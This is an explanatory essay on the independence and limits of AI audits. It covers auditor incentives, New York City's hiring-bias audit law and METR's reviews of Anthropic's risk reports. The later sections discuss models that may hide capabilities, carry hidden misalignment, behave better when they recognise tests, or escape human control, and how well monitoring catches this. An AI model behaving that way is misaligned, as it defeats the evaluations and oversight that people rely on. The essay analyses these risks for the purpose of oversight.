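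American accountants already had strict independence rules when this happened. The profession's standards forbid the party that sets up the controls from judging whether they work, and the accountant has to design the tests. State accountancy boards license the firms that sign these reports and can revoke their licences, and the firms' work is subject to periodic peer review. Some commentators recommend this model for AI auditors, but in this case the problem came to light through a leaked spreadsheet, not through these safeguards.

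One reason is that each customer saw only one report. Anyone who compared ten of them would have noticed the repetition, but the reports were confidential and no authority collected them. The Illinois legislature did better, perhaps by accident, by requiring developers to send officials a copy of every audit. But there are so few developers that officials will have few reports to compare, and the developers will have blacked out parts of them.

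### Evaluators who need to be invited back

Several of the groups that test frontier models for dangerous abilities are non-profits, and for them the fee may matter less than access. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such groups, asks developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories. The forum wants developers to use evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that take no reward tied to their findings. It also wants each company to have several evaluators, free to say publicly where they disagree. That last condition could act as a kind of re-check.

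The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these conditions fall well short. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that the employment check in the forum's longer standard on independence misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that donors to an evaluator need not disclose their stakes in AI companies. His most important point is that no such standard can deal with future access, because a developer that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator again.

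In the inequality, future invitations to evaluate and future job offers both count as income from a lenient report. A developer does not break a rule against paying for results by offering an evaluator a job at four times her salary in the middle of an assessment.

Bak-Coleman's other essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), describes the forum's twelve members as closely tied to the AI industry through foundations, billionaire donors and staff who move back and forth. The head of one member organisation used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Bak-Coleman is openly scornful of the idea that AI could destroy humanity, which many of these groups take seriously, and he gives no example of a softened report. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them, so a strict ban on former employees would exclude many of the best testers.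 A ban on taking a job at those companies for a year or two after testing would exclude fewer.

Donor funding at least replaces money from the company being tested. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the developers they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer choose their own. This resembles Gujarat's central pool.

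### Changing who picks, who pays and who looks again

The Gujarat package would need some changes to work for frontier developers. A new auditor in Gujarat could learn a textile plant in a day, but learning how a developer trains, tests and guards its models takes months. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in settings like that. A state agency could appoint an auditor for a single, nonrenewable term of, say, three years, which the developer could not end. The auditor could then gain only a later job from the developer's goodwill, and a waiting period before taking such a job could address that.

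Developers would reasonably object that a randomly chosen firm may also audit a competitor, or be careless with secrets worth billions of dollars. An agency could let each developer strike one or two names from the list, as lawyers do with jurors, but with only a handful of qualified firms that would come close to letting the developer choose. Assignment also removes the reward for good work, because an excellent auditor gets no more clients than a mediocre one. In Gujarat the accuracy bonus made up for this. An agency could pay a similar bonus to AI auditors who find faults that officials or a second team already know about.

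Payment is the easiest part of the arrangement to change. Developers could pay a compulsory fee to the agency, which would hire the auditor, much as American banks fund their examiners. In 2008 the credit rating agencies agreed to a weaker version with New York's attorney general, under which they would take payment up front. That makes it harder for a client to withhold money from a strict rater, but the client can still hire a different one next time.

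Re-checking would be practical for the parts of an audit that consist of tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on dates that neither the auditor nor the developer knew in advance. The developer must also be unable to prepare for the questions, and there is already a way to ensure this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a pilot in which, according to Google's researchers, the company cannot see the outside evaluator's test prompts.

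If legislators leave the choice of auditor to developers, they could still make changing auditors embarrassing. A company listed on an American stock exchange that drops its auditor must say so in a public filing and disclose any recent disagreement with the auditor over the accounts. Illinois has no equivalent rule for AI developers. Such a rule would cost almost nothing, and in the worked example it would lower the 60 percent chance that an honest auditor loses the client.

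Who chooses and pays the auditor does not determine what happens after an honest report. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people" and overlook the harms that affect people most. Miranda Bogen, one of its writers, led work on responsible AI at Meta before joining the Center. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation.

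The pollution figures from Gujarat support her view. The reform made auditors report more honestly on plants at every pollution level, but only the dirtiest plants cleaned up, because the board rarely took strong action against the others. Similarly, if an auditor reports that an Illinois developer broke a promise, the developer could find it cheaper to pay the fine, which is at most $1 million for a first violation, than to delay a model by a week.

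## Whether AI audits test what the law is about

An auditor can report every result honestly and still measure the wrong thing. The longest record of this in AI comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers may use a covered tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell applicants about the tool. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), a study based on interviews with 16 auditors and other practitioners, reports that the law's sponsor on the city council wanted to curb unjust hiring practices.

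### The number the city requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool advanced. The auditor then divides that rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The figures below are invented.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
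|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 100 | 32 | 32% | 1.00 |
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.94 |
| Black | 200 | 45 | 22.5% | 0.70 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and the employer may then have to justify its selection method. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer in the example can post its 0.70 and keep using the tool.

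Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI for them, according to a legal brief from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Illinois employers therefore have to worry about whether their tools lead to discrimination, even if nobody audits them.

### What the ratio leaves out

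Most obviously, the audits don't test whether the tool can tell good candidates from bad ones. A tool that advanced applicants by lottery would be useless to the employer, but it would pass a bias audit because its impact ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample.

Equal selection rates can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group could do the job well. The tool advances 40 men, 36 of them qualified, and 40 women, 20 of them qualified. The impact ratio is 1, but 72 percent of the qualified men advance, compared with 40 percent of the qualified women. Unqualified women also advance at a rate of 40 percent.

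Requiring the ratio is reasonable because employers can calculate selection rates from their own records. They can't easily supply the data for a test of accuracy, since they never learn how the people they rejected would have performed. But this doesn't justify requiring only the ratio, because an auditor could at least check whether the scores of people who were hired predicted how well they later worked.

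The rules use a different measure for tools that give each applicant a score. The auditor counts how many people in each group scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. Employers rarely interview half of their applicants, though. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are men, the same ratio for interviews is 0.25.

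The audit also covers only sex and race, so it can miss a tool that rejects older or disabled applicants. It examines only the tool, so its figures don't show what recruiters do with the output.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were obeying the law. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, as a job seeker would, with up to half an hour for each. The researchers ended up with 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

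The data can't show that 95 percent of employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgment or "substantially assists" it. The city's rules narrow that to cases where the tool's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same ranking software. One tells recruiters to call the top twenty names, and the other tells them to give the ranking no more weight than the application letter. Only the first needs an audit, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers how it uses the tool.

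Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have done the audit but withheld the report, sent its notices by email, or posted everything somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and some aren't, but outsiders can't tell them apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 reports would mean that 90 percent complied if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 9 percent if 200 did.

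Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its tools for New York jobs, a change in conduct that does not clearly make hiring fairer.

The gap in scope was deliberate. Groves and colleagues read the public comments on the draft rules and found that vendors had pressed for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that "substantially assist" would let employers declare themselves exempt, but the final rules kept the phrase.

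Employers with bad results also have a reason not to post them. The fine runs from $500 to $1,500 a day, at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.70 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Several auditors told the researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The grievance procedures that Edelman studied protected employers in court whether or not they worked, but a published bias audit can be used against the employer.

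That may explain why the published results look good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Neither piece of evidence is strong alone, since the auditors may remember their worst clients best, but together they suggest that the published results are better than those of the market as a whole.

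### What the auditors did

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit report they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports contained 116 audits by 11 auditors. About 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had posted a report. Several of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stricter rules, but they published their data and code.

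In this larger sample, 53 percent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less at odds with the nine in 386 than it seems, because a report typically contains dozens of ratios, one for each group and combination of groups, and a single low ratio puts an audit in the 53 percent.

Auditors made some of the errors themselves. In 54 percent of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the law requires. This was mostly because auditors differed over which groups counted for the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

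The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16 percent of reports used it. At least one auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit will find no bias in any tool, because the scores don't come from the tool and random scores don't favor any group.

The auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed described similar problems. The city's rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors said it still happened, often based on names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. One auditor pointed out that the guidance includes almost no instructions on sampling, so someone in bad faith could "pick rows that would give stellar results".

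Missing data did more damage than any of this. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *a* who applied, and *x* further applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

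If 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, the published ratio for women would be 0.9. But another 50 applicants might not have stated their sex. If all of them were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45 out of 150 and the ratio 0.6. If all were women and all advanced, the ratio would be about 1.27. Across the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. Under the more realistic assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, Gerchick and colleagues found that 28 percent could.

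One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor declared a failure.

A better auditor could have avoided these mistakes, but other problems came from the rules. The rules let employers pool data from the same tool, so an applicant reading one company's audit may be looking mostly at other companies' hiring. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and the results seem to come from the same analysis. The law also binds only the employer, but the vendor usually holds the data. The auditor therefore has to persuade the vendor to share it, and the vendor may have a confidentiality agreement with the client.

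The city also did not settle who counts as an auditor. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed did four different jobs under that title. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried it out, some advised on reducing bias, and some certified other people's audits. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same company. Several auditors still thought the law worthwhile because it made clients discuss their use of AI for the first time. One saw it as a flawed but necessary first attempt.

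### What the city checked

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's department looked at 32 companies that had posted audits and found one problem, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and method, and public posting. One company could account for several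 of the 17. The comparison covers only companies that had posted audits, so it doesn't show what happened at those that hadn't.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's telephone line, and only three reached the right place. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a perfect telephone line would have received few complaints, because an applicant who never learns that software rejected her can't complain about it.

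The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that limited resources meant it could act only on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included getting technical help to review audits and checking whether employers renew them each year. It refused to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, and did not commit to fully investigating the 17 cases.

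Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement and advise employers to prepare for it. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, including the HireVue ones with matching results.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits and fewer arithmetic errors. It would not change the lack of a minimum ratio, the median cut-off or the exemption that employers grant themselves, because only the city can change those. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which the audits were not designed to measure.

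### A kept promise and a safe model

New York has a standard measure but no pass mark. Frontier developers set their own pass marks, and no standard measure exists for them. The coming Illinois audits will mainly check a developer against its own framework, and the test in the White House accord is whether controls work as the company intended.

Auditing a company against its own promises rewards companies that promise little. Suppose developer A promises to run ten dangerous-capability tests on each new model and runs nine, while developer B promises to "assess risks as appropriate" and runs one. An honest auditor would report a failure at A and none at B, even though A knows far more about its model.

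A developer's compliance with its own framework shows that its model is safe only if the framework lists the dangers that matter, its thresholds are set well below the point of disaster, its tests would detect a model crossing a threshold, and the safeguards would then work. An auditor who checks only compliance with the framework can do the job properly without examining any of these conditions.

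Such audits are useful because a developer under pressure to release may skip a test, and an outsider with access to the records can catch that. The finding is also hard to dispute, because the developer wrote the rule. But the developer can change the rule, and an Illinois auditor would then apply the new one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A developer can have good reasons to revise a threshold.

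### What METR was able to see

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has gone beyond this kind of compliance check and reviewed whether Anthropic's case for safety is sound. In October 2026 it examined the August report's section on misalignment, which is when models pursue aims their developer did not intend. The August report covers models as of 15 July.

Anthropic's argument there rests on three main claims: the models are probably not hiding strong abilities, they probably have no severe hidden misalignment, and if they did, monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Anthropic's own model, Claude.

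For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers had also used internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

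METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put much less weight on their training or the safeguards around them, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

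METR also said it was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which matters more than its verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader is 80 percent sure the risk is low. If a review would agree with the company 95 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high, its agreement raises the reader's confidence only to 84 percent. If the review would agree only 10 percent of the time when the risk is high, its agreement raises that confidence to 97 percent.

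Part of the difficulty is that a reviewer working from a document can find a weak step in an argument, but not an incident that the company failed to notice or left out. The other part is that the evidence may not be independent. Anthropic supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely with four strands of evidence: its earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it trained these models, and its tests of their behaviour. It rates each strand as weaker than the conclusion, which is sound if the strands are independent. If each one cut the odds of a hidden fault to a third, even odds would fall to 1 to 81, a chance of about 1 percent. But if all four share a blind spot, they may count as only one, which would leave a 25 percent chance. One possible blind spot, which the report itself names, is that models may recognise tests more often than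 Anthropic believes and behave better in them.

### More access, and evidence that is hard to read

Five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. The company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The reviewers of the misalignment section had started work earlier and did not have this access.

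Two assessments published on 5 November did have much wider access. They concerned a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. In a compliance audit, the possible crossing would have been the main finding, while someone who cared only about safety would have stopped at the low risk. The two findings can both be true because an early-warning threshold is supposed to come before the danger.

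METR's access did not make the evidence easy to interpret. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what the evaluators saw had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Even an evaluator who knew everything the company knew would share its uncertainty. The public knows less, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

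Outside review can still change what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) judged that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had published the report on time would have missed this problem.

METR has avoided calling its own work an "audit". In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". Companies looking for an auditor under the White House accord may be tempted to treat its reports as audits.

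### What today's tests can establish

When a model breaks into a test network, testers learn that it can break into that kind of network. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may not have tried.

The only solid way to show that a model can't do something dangerous is to find easier tasks of the same kind that it fails, and such tasks are running out. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. Partly on other evidence, METR judged the model probably unable to automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. METR (2026) disclosed in September that for the next version, Mythos 5.1, it had relied mostly on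 information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR had ten working days for a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR approved the final version.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR's October verdict rested mainly on what the models could not do, so it could go out of date within a few releases.

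Behaviour is harder to test than ability, because a model that can cause harm may do so only rarely. If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests, we can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar cases. At a million tasks a day, that could still mean up to about 1,000 bad actions daily. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model can't tell the two apart.

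| Claim about a developer or model | What an outsider can establish now |
|---|---|
| It ran the tests it promised | Yes, with access to the records |
| The model can do a dangerous task | Yes, if it does the task in a test |
| The model cannot do the task | Weakly, and less so as models outgrow the tests |
| The model will behave well in use | Only that misbehaviour was rare in the cases tested |
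| Monitoring would catch misbehaviour | Partly, by planting known examples and counting how many it flags |
| The overall risk is low | An informed judgment that another expert might not share |

An auditor can answer the questions in the top row with ordinary skills, and a law that asks for an audit will get at least that. Legislators care about the questions in the bottom row. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support the way people talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

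Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Companies will resist publishing evidence that would help competitors or criminals. A partial substitute would be to have two teams review the same private evidence separately and write down their conclusions before comparing them. Besides METR, Anthropic already works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. If METR and a second team with the same access disagreed about whether a threshold had been crossed, readers would learn how much the answer depended on the evaluator, even if none of the evidence were published.
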